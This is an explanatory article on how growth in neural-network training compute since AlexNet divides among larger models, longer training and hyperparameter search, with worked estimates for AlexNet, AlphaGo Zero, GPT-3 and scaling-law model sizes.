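# How the growth in neural network training compute since AlexNet was divided between larger models, longer training and search

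## What training compute is and how its growth can be divided

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers like this measure because they can estimate it for very different systems, built years apart, from a few published facts. Accounts of its growth in neural networks usually start with AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. *AI and Compute*, an analysis published by OpenAI in 2018, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017; the growth has continued since.

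A laboratory can use more operations by building a bigger network, showing it more examples, or training many networks and keeping the best one. The first step in working out how much of the growth went to each is to count the operations a network performs during training.

### Counting the operations of a training run

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. For each example, the computer runs a forward pass, from input to output, and measures the error, which is how far the output is from the right answer. It then runs a backward pass, from output to input, to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and adjusts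 the parameters to reduce it. One sweep through the whole training set is an epoch. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a token is their basic unit of training data, as an image is for AlexNet.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Most of the work is multiplying a number by a weight and adding the result to a running sum, which counts as two FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training on an example takes about three times as much as running the model on it. For large totals, OpenAI used the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

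With these conventions anyone who knows a network's design can count its training compute directly. OpenAI did so for AlexNet:

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

That comes to 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. (OpenAI prints 0.0054, presumably because it rounded the inputs for display.)

Where a paper says too little about the design, OpenAI worked from the hardware instead. AlexNet's creators wrote that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs), each with a top speed of about 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. No chip keeps up its top speed through a real run, since it spends part of the time waiting for data, and OpenAI assumed that GPUs reach a third of it:

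2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP a second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI puts AlexNet's training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting operations and estimating from hardware rely on separate inputs, so it is reassuring that they agree here, though they agree less closely for some other systems. For an architecture search that Google ran, the operation count gives 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware estimate gives 31. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, and checked most of its figures with the people who had built the systems. A few entries are much rougher. For Google's translation system, OpenAI multiplied the hardware estimate by about 32, the geometric midpoint between 10 and 100, because the production model had used far more data than the published one.

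The main weakness of the hardware method is that it must assume the chips' utilisation, the fraction of their top speed that they actually reach. *Estimation*, the handbook to the AI model database run by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts utilisation at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed only 10 per cent. Raising the assumption from 10 per cent to the handbook's range multiplies an estimate by three to five. The handbook recommends counting operations instead when enough information is available.

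The two methods also divide training compute differently. Counting operations divides it into the operations per example and the number of examples processed. The hardware method divides it into the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully they were used. Either division is valid, but mixing them leads to double counting. A laboratory that doubles its training data needs more chips, faster chips or a longer run to supply the extra operations, so counting both the added data and the added chips would count the same growth twice. Changes in the hardware factors can also cancel out, as when a laboratory doubles its chips and halves its training time, which leaves total compute unchanged.

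### Cost per example, training length and number of trials

The split by purpose has a compact form in a position paper from the Allen Institute for AI, whose main plea is that researchers should report what their results cost. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wrote the cost of a result R as

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training set and H the number of hyperparameter experiments. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers fix before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the weights, and finding good ones usually means training the model several times over.

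The paper calls the formula a simplification for two reasons. The first problem is that it ignores epochs, which is easy to fix by counting an example in D each time the network processes it. For a single run, compute then equals E × D, rather than just being proportional to it, provided that E includes the backward pass. For AlexNet, E is 4.5 billion FLOP and D is 108 million images. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that trials use different amounts of compute, because changing the settings can make the network larger or smaller. Multiplying by H is therefore exact only if the average trial uses as much compute as the final run.

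For language models E has a simple value. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiply-add per token, which is 2 FLOP, and the backward pass adds 4. Training on a token therefore costs about 6 FLOP per parameter, and a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens needs

C ≈ 6ND

This is a rule of thumb, and a worked example from Epoch AI shows how far off it can be. The original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. OpenAI's figure, converted from petaflop/s-days, is 7.7 × 10^18. Most of the gap between the rule and Epoch's count comes from the embedding tables, which translate each token into a list of numbers. These tables held about 62 million of the parameters, but looking up entries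 in them takes almost no arithmetic. In a model with many billions of parameters, they affect the estimate much less.

The 6N rule fails for two kinds of network. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so 6N overstates the compute unless N counts only the active parameters, those the token uses. Image networks like AlexNet apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the picture, so 6N far understates their compute per example. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to E when comparing AlexNet with a language model.

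Because the factors multiply, their joint effect can be divided using logarithms, which add, but not by subtraction. Suppose a laboratory increases compute per example (E) 50-fold and training length (D) 20-fold, so that training compute rises 1,000-fold. The base-10 logarithms of 50 and 20 are 1.70 and 1.30, which add up to 3, the logarithm of 1,000. A factor's log share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of the total growth, which here gives 57 per cent to compute per example and 43 per cent to training length. The shares do not depend on the base of the logarithm or the order in which the changes came. A factor that shrank has a negative share.

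If the same laboratory also goes from one trial to ten, total compute rises 10,000-fold and the shares become 42 per cent for E, 33 per cent for D and 25 per cent for H. The shares change even though the final model is the same, because any log share depends on what the total includes.

Bad estimates also have fairly little effect on log shares when the growth is large. If an estimate for one of the two systems being compared is off by a factor of 3, the error amounts to 9 percentage points of a 300,000-fold rise, but 48 points of a tenfold rise. Comparisons between systems with similar compute are therefore not very informative.

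### How fast compute has grown

OpenAI estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year, compared with doubling about every two years between 1959 and 2012. Nearly all later estimates based on more data have found slower growth after 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found a doubling time of just under six months. Epoch AI has since extended the record to September 2025. Its headline figure for growth since 2010 is 4.4-fold a year, while the underlying regression gives 4.7-fold. It has also fitted a separate trend to frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest when they were released.

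| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI's window | 31 | Sept 2012–Dec 2017 | 3.7 months | about 9.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, longer window | 93 | Sept 2012–Feb 2022 | 5.7 months | about 4.3x |
| Epoch AI, frontier models | running top 10 | 2010–May 2024 | about 5 months | 5.3x |
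| Epoch AI, notable models | 428 | 2010–Sept 2025 | about 5.5 months | 4.4x–4.7x |

The second row shows that the choice of period explains much of the disagreement. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period, they found nearly the same doubling time as OpenAI, with a range of 2.8 to 6.2 months, so OpenAI had not miscounted. Compute either grew unusually fast during those five years or appeared to because of where the period ended.

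The effect of which systems were sampled is hard to separate from the effect of the period covered. OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. Sevilla and colleagues chose theirs mainly for citations, historical importance or advances in performance, so their sample includes many systems that used little compute. OpenAI's series also ended with DeepMind's Go programs, which used far more compute than other systems of the time. Such outliers make the trend steeper when they come at the end of a series, but make later growth look flat when they fall in the middle of a longer one. Sevilla and colleagues recount an earlier case of the second effect, in which Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled. His evidence was that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

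Sevilla and colleagues suggest that training compute either followed a single trend that slowed after 2017 or split into two trends in late 2015, when a separate class of very large company-funded models appeared. These models used about a hundred times as much compute as the rest. Their compute has since grown more slowly, doubling about every ten months, while that of ordinary research models has kept growing at its earlier rate. Sevilla and colleagues lean towards the separate class but acknowledge that the data allow other interpretations, which seems right given that the fit includes fewer than twenty large models. Two years later, Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master out of its preferred fit for the frontier. In that fit, frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, compared with 3.3-fold if the two models are included.

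Epoch AI leaves them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. That also seems to explain why its estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ so much. Epoch AI formerly listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, in line with OpenAI's estimate, but its more recent table puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet. The lower number is about what the network updates would take without the games. If so, excluding data generation from "training" shrinks the AlphaGo Zero estimate by a factor of more than 200. E × D × H has no separate term for the compute used to generate data.

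The total to date depends much less on such choices. Epoch AI puts AlexNet at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. That is an increase of roughly a billion times, or nine orders of magnitude, equivalent to thirty doublings at an average of five months each. As of July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. Developers often keep such figures to themselves, so larger runs may well have taken place, but a run three times the size would add only half an order of magnitude. Estimates for closed models can also be very loose. GPT-4's is based on second-hand reports, and Epoch AI allows a factor of about 31 either way for estimates of that kind. Even an error that large in Grok 4's figure would leave growth of at least seven orders of magnitude.

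### The factor that the totals leave out

Nearly all these numbers describe a single training run. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run because papers often do not report how many times a model was trained to choose its settings. Epoch AI does the same because researchers seldom disclose the compute that did not go directly into the finished model. Schwartz and colleagues had already criticized this lack of reporting in 2019. For most systems, then, the published total is E × D and does not include H.

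One exception in OpenAI's list is Google's architecture search, whose entry covers all 12,800 networks that the search trained. That total therefore includes H, while AlexNet's does not, so a line drawn through both compares a whole research project with one run. Knowing H for recent models would not be enough to fix this, because calculating its log share requires the factor at both the start and the end of the period, and nobody has published how many networks the Toronto group trained before the one that won.

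The published totals are therefore not enough to divide training compute three ways. Where a system's design and data are public, the compute for its final run can be divided between cost per example and training length. Estimating the number of trials requires other evidence, such as the company accounts Epoch AI has used to estimate what a few developers spend on research compute apart from their final runs.

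## The growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, system by system

The appendix to OpenAI's analysis lists the multiply-adds in a forward pass, the number of training examples and the number of epochs for several systems. Dividing these numbers by AlexNet's shows how each system used its extra compute. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image and processed 108 million images, counting repeats.

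### Larger image networks and architecture search

VGG (University of Oxford, 2014) and ResNet (Microsoft, 2015) were deeper networks than AlexNet, built for the same ImageNet task. Google's Neural Architecture Search (2016) was a program that proposed network designs and trained each one to see how well it performed. The ratios in the table are calculated from OpenAI's inputs, but OpenAI did not divide them in this way.

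| System | Cost per example (E) | Training length (D) | Number of trials (H) | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG | 21x | 0.8x | 1 | 18x |
| ResNet | 15x | 1.4x | 1 | 22x |
| Neural Architecture Search | 13x | 0.02x per network | 12,800x | about 4,000x |

The totals come from unrounded figures. H is 1 for the first three systems because OpenAI counted only their final runs.

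Nearly all the growth in training compute from AlexNet to VGG and ResNet came from compute per example (E). All three systems trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, so the number of examples processed (D) differs only because AlexNet went through them 90 times, VGG 74 times and ResNet 128 times. In log shares, E accounts for 107 per cent of VGG's growth and D for minus 7 per cent. For ResNet, the split is 89 per cent to E and 11 per cent to D. ResNet used less compute per image than VGG, at 11.4 billion multiply-adds against 16 billion, and its total is higher only because it trained for longer.

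These ratios are fairly reliable because the designs are public and anyone can count the operations. For VGG, the count gives 0.098 petaflop/s-days and the hardware estimate gives 0.12.

In the architecture search, each network trained on 50,000 images for 50 epochs, or 2.5 million images in total, and used less than a third of AlexNet's compute. The search used 4,000 times AlexNet's compute because it trained 12,800 networks. The log shares of this growth are 114 per cent for the number of networks (H), 31 per cent for compute per image (E) and minus 45 per cent for images processed per network (D). OpenAI assumed 10 billion multiply-adds per image for every network, although the designs must have varied in size. Even if the true average were a third of that, the number of networks would still account for more than all the growth.

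The growth is also hard to divide fully for two other large entries. Xception, an image classifier from Google, used roughly 900 times as much compute as AlexNet, but OpenAI worked this out from 60 GPUs running for 30 days, which doesn't show the balance between E and D. Google's translation system used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. At least part of that growth clearly went to longer training, because the production model had 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the published one, although it went through the data only once instead of ten times.

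### AlphaGo Zero: weight updates and self-play

The headline figure of more than 300,000-fold growth comes from AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's appendix has no calculation for that system, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports nearly everything needed to make one.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned from games against itself. To choose each move, it ran 1,600 simulations, each following a line of play to a new position, which the network evaluated. DeepMind then trained the network on positions from recent games to predict the move probabilities the search had produced and the winner of the game. The improved network played stronger games in the next round. Compute was thus used to play games, which needs only forward passes, and to update the weights, which also needs backward passes.

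DeepMind built two versions of AlphaGo Zero, and the stronger one trained for 40 days. Its network has one convolutional layer followed by 39 blocks of two convolutional layers each. Nearly all of these layers have 256 filters, which are small grids of weights that scan the board for patterns. One such layer holds 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000, and the whole network holds about 46 million. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports 60 million parameters for AlexNet, so AlphaGo Zero had fewer parameters even though its training used 300,000 times as much compute.

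AlphaGo Zero's network needed 22 times as much compute per example as AlexNet. It applies its filters at all 361 points of the board, so its 46 million weights require about 16.6 billion multiply-adds per position. Most of AlexNet's weights are in its final layers, which use each weight only once per image.

The network processed 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, so the weight updates took:

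3.1 million × 2,048 positions × 16.6 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 7 petaflop/s-days, or 1,300 times AlexNet's total, because E rose 22-fold and D rose 59-fold. It is close to the 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP in Epoch AI's recent table, which supports the view that Epoch's figure leaves out the games.

For self-play, Silver and colleagues reported 29 million games but not how long they lasted on average. Assuming 200 moves per game gives:

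29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 evaluations × 16.6 billion multiply-adds × 2 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Generating AlphaGo Zero's self-play games took about 630,000 times AlexNet's total training compute and 490 times the compute for the weight updates. The gap between games and updates arose because choosing each move took 1,600 forward passes, whereas learning from a position took as much compute as three. Training used each position about once, since the games produced about 5.8 billion positions and the updates processed 6.3 billion.

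The self-play estimate is about twice what OpenAI's figure implies, and it is probably too high. AlphaGo Zero resigned most games that it was clearly losing, which shortened them. After each move, it kept the relevant part of its search for the next one. It also stored its evaluations of positions, so it could reuse them when a different order of moves led to the same position. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the more efficient program KataGo, took 20 per cent off its estimate of self-play compute for a similar program, ELF, to account for stored positions. The same discount would reduce AlphaGo Zero's compute to about 500,000 times AlexNet's. Reducing it to 300,000 times would require an average of only about 95 full searches per game.

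Even then, self-play would account for more than 99 per cent of the operations. Just testing new versions of the network probably took more compute than the weight updates. After every 1,000 batches, the latest version played 400 games against the best one so far, to decide which should generate the next self-play games. That makes 1.24 million test games over the whole run. At 200 moves each, they would have needed about 20 times as much compute as the updates.

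A timing test on real hardware also suggests that generating the games took far more computation than updating the weights. Days after the paper appeared, the Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto rebuilt the network and ran it on a single consumer GPU. In *Zero performance* (2017), he estimated that such a card would take about 1,700 years to generate the games, also assuming 200 moves per game. In training, the card processed 128 positions a second, so the weight updates would take about a year and a half. The ratio between the two times is larger than the ratio between the operation counts, probably because the card ran less efficiently on the small batches used for play.

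Self-play used nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute, but it accounts for only part of the growth since AlexNet. The updates alone used 1,300 times as much compute as AlexNet, and the games multiplied that by about 230, to reach 300,000 times. On a log scale, compute per example accounts for 25 per cent of the growth, training length for 32 per cent and generating data for 43 per cent. The larger network also increased the compute needed for self-play, because every evaluation used it, so its factor of 22 applies to the total and not just the updates.

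It is debatable whether AlphaGo Zero's self-play games should count in a comparison with AlexNet. The games produced AlphaGo Zero's training data, whereas AlexNet's total excludes the work people did to take and label its photographs. But the games also made the program play better, and leaving them out would omit the compute behind that improvement. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as their smaller version on records of human games. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught version was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

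### GPT-3 and the choice of example

GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, used a similar amount of training compute without self-play. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and a total of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The total excludes the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because it usually adds less than 10 per cent. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with the same title as OpenAI's analysis, put the growth since AlexNet at 600,000-fold.

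A simple first calculation suggests that longer training contributed more to this growth than larger models did. Compute per example (E) grew about 230-fold, from AlexNet's 4.5 billion FLOP per image to about 1.05 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-3, at 6 FLOP per parameter. The number of examples (D) grew about 2,800-fold, from 108 million images to 300 billion tokens. On a logarithmic scale, compute per example accounts for 41 per cent of the growth and training length for 59 per cent.

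But GPT-3 always trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one could reasonably treat a whole sequence as the example. By that count, E grew about 480,000-fold and D only 1.4-fold, to 146 million sequences. Compute per example then accounts for 98 per cent of the growth, and longer training for the rest.

Both calculations describe the same training run. Grouping tokens into larger examples multiplies E by the group size and divides D by the same number, so their product stays the same but their shares of the growth change. With three or four tokens per example, E and D would each account for about half of the growth.

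The same problem arises with Deep Speech 2, the Chinese company Baidu's speech recognition system, which processed audio in steps of a fiftieth of a second. Its training compute was about 52 times AlexNet's, calculated from OpenAI's inputs. The table shows how that growth divides for three different lengths of audio, alongside the two results for GPT-3.

| System | What counts as one example | E relative to AlexNet | D relative to AlexNet | Log share of E |
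|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | a fiftieth of a second | 0.13x | 400x | −51% |
| Deep Speech 2 | one second | 6.5x | 8x | 47% |
| Deep Speech 2 | ten seconds | 65x | 0.8x | 106% |
| GPT-3 | one token | 230x | 2,800x | 41% |
| GPT-3 | a sequence of 2,048 tokens | 480,000x | 1.4x | 98% |

Either a token or a sequence could reasonably count as one training example for GPT-3. The model predicts the next token at each point in the text and learns from its error there, much as AlexNet learned from one error per image, which favours counting tokens. But GPT-3 also processes the tokens in a sequence together and can use the earlier ones to predict the next, as AlexNet used the whole picture to choose a label. This favours counting sequences, since a picture counts as one example even though it contains many thousands of pixels.

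The sequence is a rather artificial unit, though. Brown and colleagues packed several unrelated documents into one sequence when the documents were shorter than 2,048 tokens. If they had chosen a length of 1,024, D would have doubled without the model reading any more text. The token seems better for counting how many corrections a model receives, but a token is still not equivalent to a photograph.

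Another option is to divide total compute into the number of parameters and the operations per parameter over the whole run. Between AlexNet and GPT-3, the number of parameters grew about 2,900-fold and the operations per parameter about 220-fold, which attributes 60 per cent of the growth to model size. This split does not depend on what counts as an example, but it measures something different from compute per example. By this method, AlphaGo Zero would have a smaller model than AlexNet, even though its network does 22 times as much computation on each example.

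### Comparisons with the same kind of data

The choice of unit does not affect the ratio between two systems' training lengths if both learn from the same kind of data and are measured in the same unit. For two language models, counting in groups of 500 tokens instead of single tokens would divide both lengths by 500.

Brown and colleagues give parameter and token counts for GPT-3 and three earlier language models, Google's BERT and T5 and Facebook's RoBERTa. The ratios below are based on those counts. For T5, Brown and colleagues assumed that each token uses only half of the parameters, because the model has separate parts for processing its input and generating its output.

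| GPT-3 relative to | Cost per token (E) | Tokens processed (D) | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (2018) | 490x | 1.2x | 590x |
| RoBERTa-Large (2019) | 490x | 0.15x | 74x |
| T5-11B (2019) | 32x | 0.3x | 9.5x |

In all three comparisons, compute per token accounts for nearly all of the growth or more than all of it, because GPT-3 trained on only slightly more tokens than BERT and on far fewer than RoBERTa or T5. Brown and colleagues deliberately trained on relatively few tokens, following earlier research on how performance improves with model size. They also trained a smaller version of GPT-3 that used about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large (55 petaflop/s-days against 49), with more than seven times as many parameters and about a seventh as many training tokens.

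These ratios help explain why training length seemed to account for 59 per cent of the growth between AlexNet and GPT-3. If each token counts as an example, BERT-Large used only about half as much compute per example as AlexNet but processed 2,300 times as many examples. Nearly all of the growth in D therefore comes from comparing images with text, where the unit is a matter of choice. D hardly grew from BERT to GPT-3, where the comparison is sound. Longer training may still have mattered in the move from image classifiers to language models, but the ratio of tokens to images cannot measure how much.

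AlphaGo Zero had two versions. The smaller one had about half as many layers and trained for three days, with 700,000 batches and 4.9 million self-play games. The larger one trained for 40 days. It used about twice as much compute per position and 4.4 times as many positions for weight updates, so the compute for those updates was about nine times as high. In log terms, a third of that increase came from the larger network and two thirds from longer training. The larger version also played almost six times as many games, so if the games were of similar length, self-play used about twelve times as much compute.

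VGG and ResNet can also be compared safely with AlexNet, since all three were trained on the same photographs. Comparisons within one kind of data still need some care, because larger pictures increase the compute per image without adding weights to the filters that scan them, and language models split text into tokens differently. But these differences are small compared with the factor of 2,048 between GPT-3's two possible units.

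### How the record systems of 2012 to 2020 differed

The timing of the growth also depends on whether AlphaGo Zero's total includes self-play. If it does, compute rose more than 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and at most about twofold in the next two and a half years, to GPT-3, so growth appears to have nearly stopped after 2017. If the total includes only the weight updates, compute rose 1,300-fold in the first period and about 500-fold in the second. Growth then appears to have sped up, from a doubling about every six months to one about every three and a half months.

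Whether a total includes the compute for generating data also affects forecasts. Lohn and Musser explicitly left this compute out of their analysis. But they extended a trend from OpenAI's series, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, and AlphaGo Zero's place in that series makes sense only if its total includes the compute for playing its training games. The trend predicted that the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would take about 20,000 petaflop/s-days to train, more than five times GPT-3's actual total. Lohn and Musser still judged that growth had roughly followed the trend up to GPT-3. Some of the gap may exist because GPT-3 did not have to generate its own training data.

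The growth in compute between 2012 and 2020 came from different sources in different systems. The ImageNet classifiers of 2014 and 2015 mostly used more compute per image, while Google's architecture search trained thousands of networks that each needed fairly little compute. AlphaGo Zero used a network that took more compute to run than AlexNet, trained it on more examples, and also had to generate those examples. GPT-3 was far larger than earlier language models and trained on a similar or smaller amount of text.

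One reason for the variety, according to OpenAI's account of the period, may be that between 2014 and 2016 laboratories got diminishing returns from dividing the examples in a training run among more chips, which made very large runs less worthwhile. Architecture search and self-play helped laboratories get round this limit, because thousands of networks or games can run side by side. AlphaGo Zero's weight updates, for example, ran on 64 GPUs, but playing 5.8 billion moves in 40 days, at the reported 0.4 seconds each, would have required about 670 searches running at the same time.

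## Growth in model size

GPT-3's jump in size was part of a wider acceleration. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected the parameter counts of 238 notable machine-learning systems from the 1950s to 2022. They included systems that had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a record benchmark result, or use in an important setting such as a popular search engine. A network's parameter count can usually be calculated from its design, so these figures are more reliable than estimates of compute. However, about 80 per cent of the systems date from after 2010, so the earlier trend is based on few data points.

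Language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018 and by another five between 2018 and 2022. Vision models grew more steadily, by seven orders between 1950 and 2022. The five-order increase in language models is from about 30 million parameters in 2018 to about 2 trillion for the largest systems of 2022, which overstates the typical growth. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to all their systems after 2018 and found growth of about eightfold a year, or 3.6 orders of magnitude in four years. Before 2018, growth was only about 25% a year.

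Comparing the largest ordinary language models also gives a lower figure. BERT-Large had about 350 million parameters in 2018. Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since revised). That is a rise of 3.2 orders of magnitude.

Model size began to grow faster about three years after the separate class of very compute-intensive models appeared. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that interest shifted towards language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

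### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

From 2020, notable language models fell into two groups, one below 20 billion parameters and one above 70 billion, with very few in between. Model size grew about threefold a year in the lower group. In the upper group, it did not grow between 2020 and 2022.

Villalobos and colleagues simulated steady exponential growth with random scatter to see whether the gap could have arisen by chance. They put the probability of so wide a gap at about 1 in 100,000 for the whole dataset, but at 1 in 50 for language models alone. The second figure seems fairer because the gap appears mostly among language models. The dataset also includes only the largest model from each paper, so it omits a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

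Villalobos and colleagues favour two explanations, one of which concerns engineering. A single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Beyond that, developers normally have to split the model across several machines, which communicate more slowly, and rewrite much of their code. They face this same work however far a model exceeds the limit, so a very large model justifies it better than one of 40 billion parameters. But the developers Villalobos and colleagues contacted did not name this threshold as a major factor in their decisions.

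The other explanation is competition. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, so a laboratory that wanted to beat it had to build something bigger or find a new method. Most models above the gap had set records for generating English or Chinese text, while those below it mostly served other purposes. But word2vec, an earlier language system, made a similar jump in size and no gap followed. Villalobos and colleagues still considered competition the better-supported explanation, though they were not very confident that it was sufficient.

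"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" (2022) found that few language models released since 2020 had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. It proposed that researchers were building models larger than GPT-3 to outperform it, and that models above 20 billion parameters needed different parallelism techniques, which made mid-sized models less efficient to train. The paper predicted that the gap would disappear within a couple of years, and it did. Epoch AI lists LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B in early 2023 and Yi-34B later that year. This fits the competition explanation fairly well, since DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla had by then outperformed a much larger model on many tasks, which showed that a competitive model didn't have to be larger than GPT-3. It doesn't rule out the engineering explanation, because hardware and software had also improved.

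### The scaling law behind the larger models

Laboratories also had a quantitative reason to build larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, training data and compute. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The researchers trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding tables, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, each a weight update based on a batch of about half a million tokens.

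When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. The shape of the network mattered much less, and the ratio of width to depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a similar law to the size of the dataset, with an exponent of 0.095. Since this is larger than 0.076, it might seem to favour spending extra compute on data, an apparent contradiction that the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But the data law describes what happens when text is scarce and a model reads the same stock until it stops improving. A laboratory with plenty of text and a fixed compute budget has a different choice to make, between a larger model and more steps. For that choice, Kaplan and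 colleagues used

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

where S is the number of steps, adjusted for batch size, and N_c and S_c are constants. The first term is the loss that would remain however long the model trained, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. Doubling the steps cuts the second term by about 40 per cent, so it soon becomes small, and from then on only a larger model can reduce the loss by much.

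Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a laboratory should stop training a model when its loss is still about 10 per cent above the value it would reach with unlimited training. They assumed that researchers usually continued to within 2 per cent. By their estimate, a model 2.7 times as large as one trained that far could reach the same loss with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 per cent less compute.

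The best division of a compute budget C followed from their measurements:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

For a budget 100 times as large, the rule recommends a model 29 times as large (100^0.73) and 3.5 times as many tokens (100^0.27). On a log scale, 73 per cent of the growth in compute goes to model size and 27 per cent to training length. Most of the extra tokens go into larger batches, which grow threefold, while the number of steps rises by only 15 per cent. Relying on larger batches was convenient because a laboratory can spread them over more chips, whereas steps have to follow one another.

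According to the fitted constants, the best use of 1 petaflop/s-day is to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. With 100 petaflop/s-days, the best choice is about 37 billion parameters and 70 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter falls from about 15 to about 2. These budgets assume very small batches, and training at the recommended batch size takes about twice the compute.

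### The models that followed the rule

GPT-3 appeared four months after the scaling study. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Its training text was only 14 times as large, at 570 gigabytes compared with 40, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report.

Brown and colleagues found that the relation between compute and loss held for two more orders of magnitude of compute than Kaplan and colleagues had tested, with at most a slight departure. Several workshop participants expected much larger models to continue the improvement. The table shows some of the large models that came next. Its token count for PaLM comes from the textbook, and those for BLOOM and GLM-130B come from Epoch AI.

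| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 379 billion | 2.2 |
| GLM-130B (2022) | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 |

None of these developers followed the rule exactly. Kaplan and colleagues' constants, extended to GPT-3's budget, give about 300 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was smaller and trained for longer than they suggest. Such a departure requires only modestly more compute, since the same study found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 per cent more. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and larger model size accounted for 54 per cent of that growth in log terms, well short of the rule's 73 per cent.

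Kaplan and colleagues also knew that their laws would eventually break down. If data grows as slowly as the rule recommends, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of the estimated compute that same year, and PaLM's later exceeded it. In 2022, DeepMind researchers revised the rule to give data a much larger share of any increase in compute.

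### Where parameter count and compute diverge

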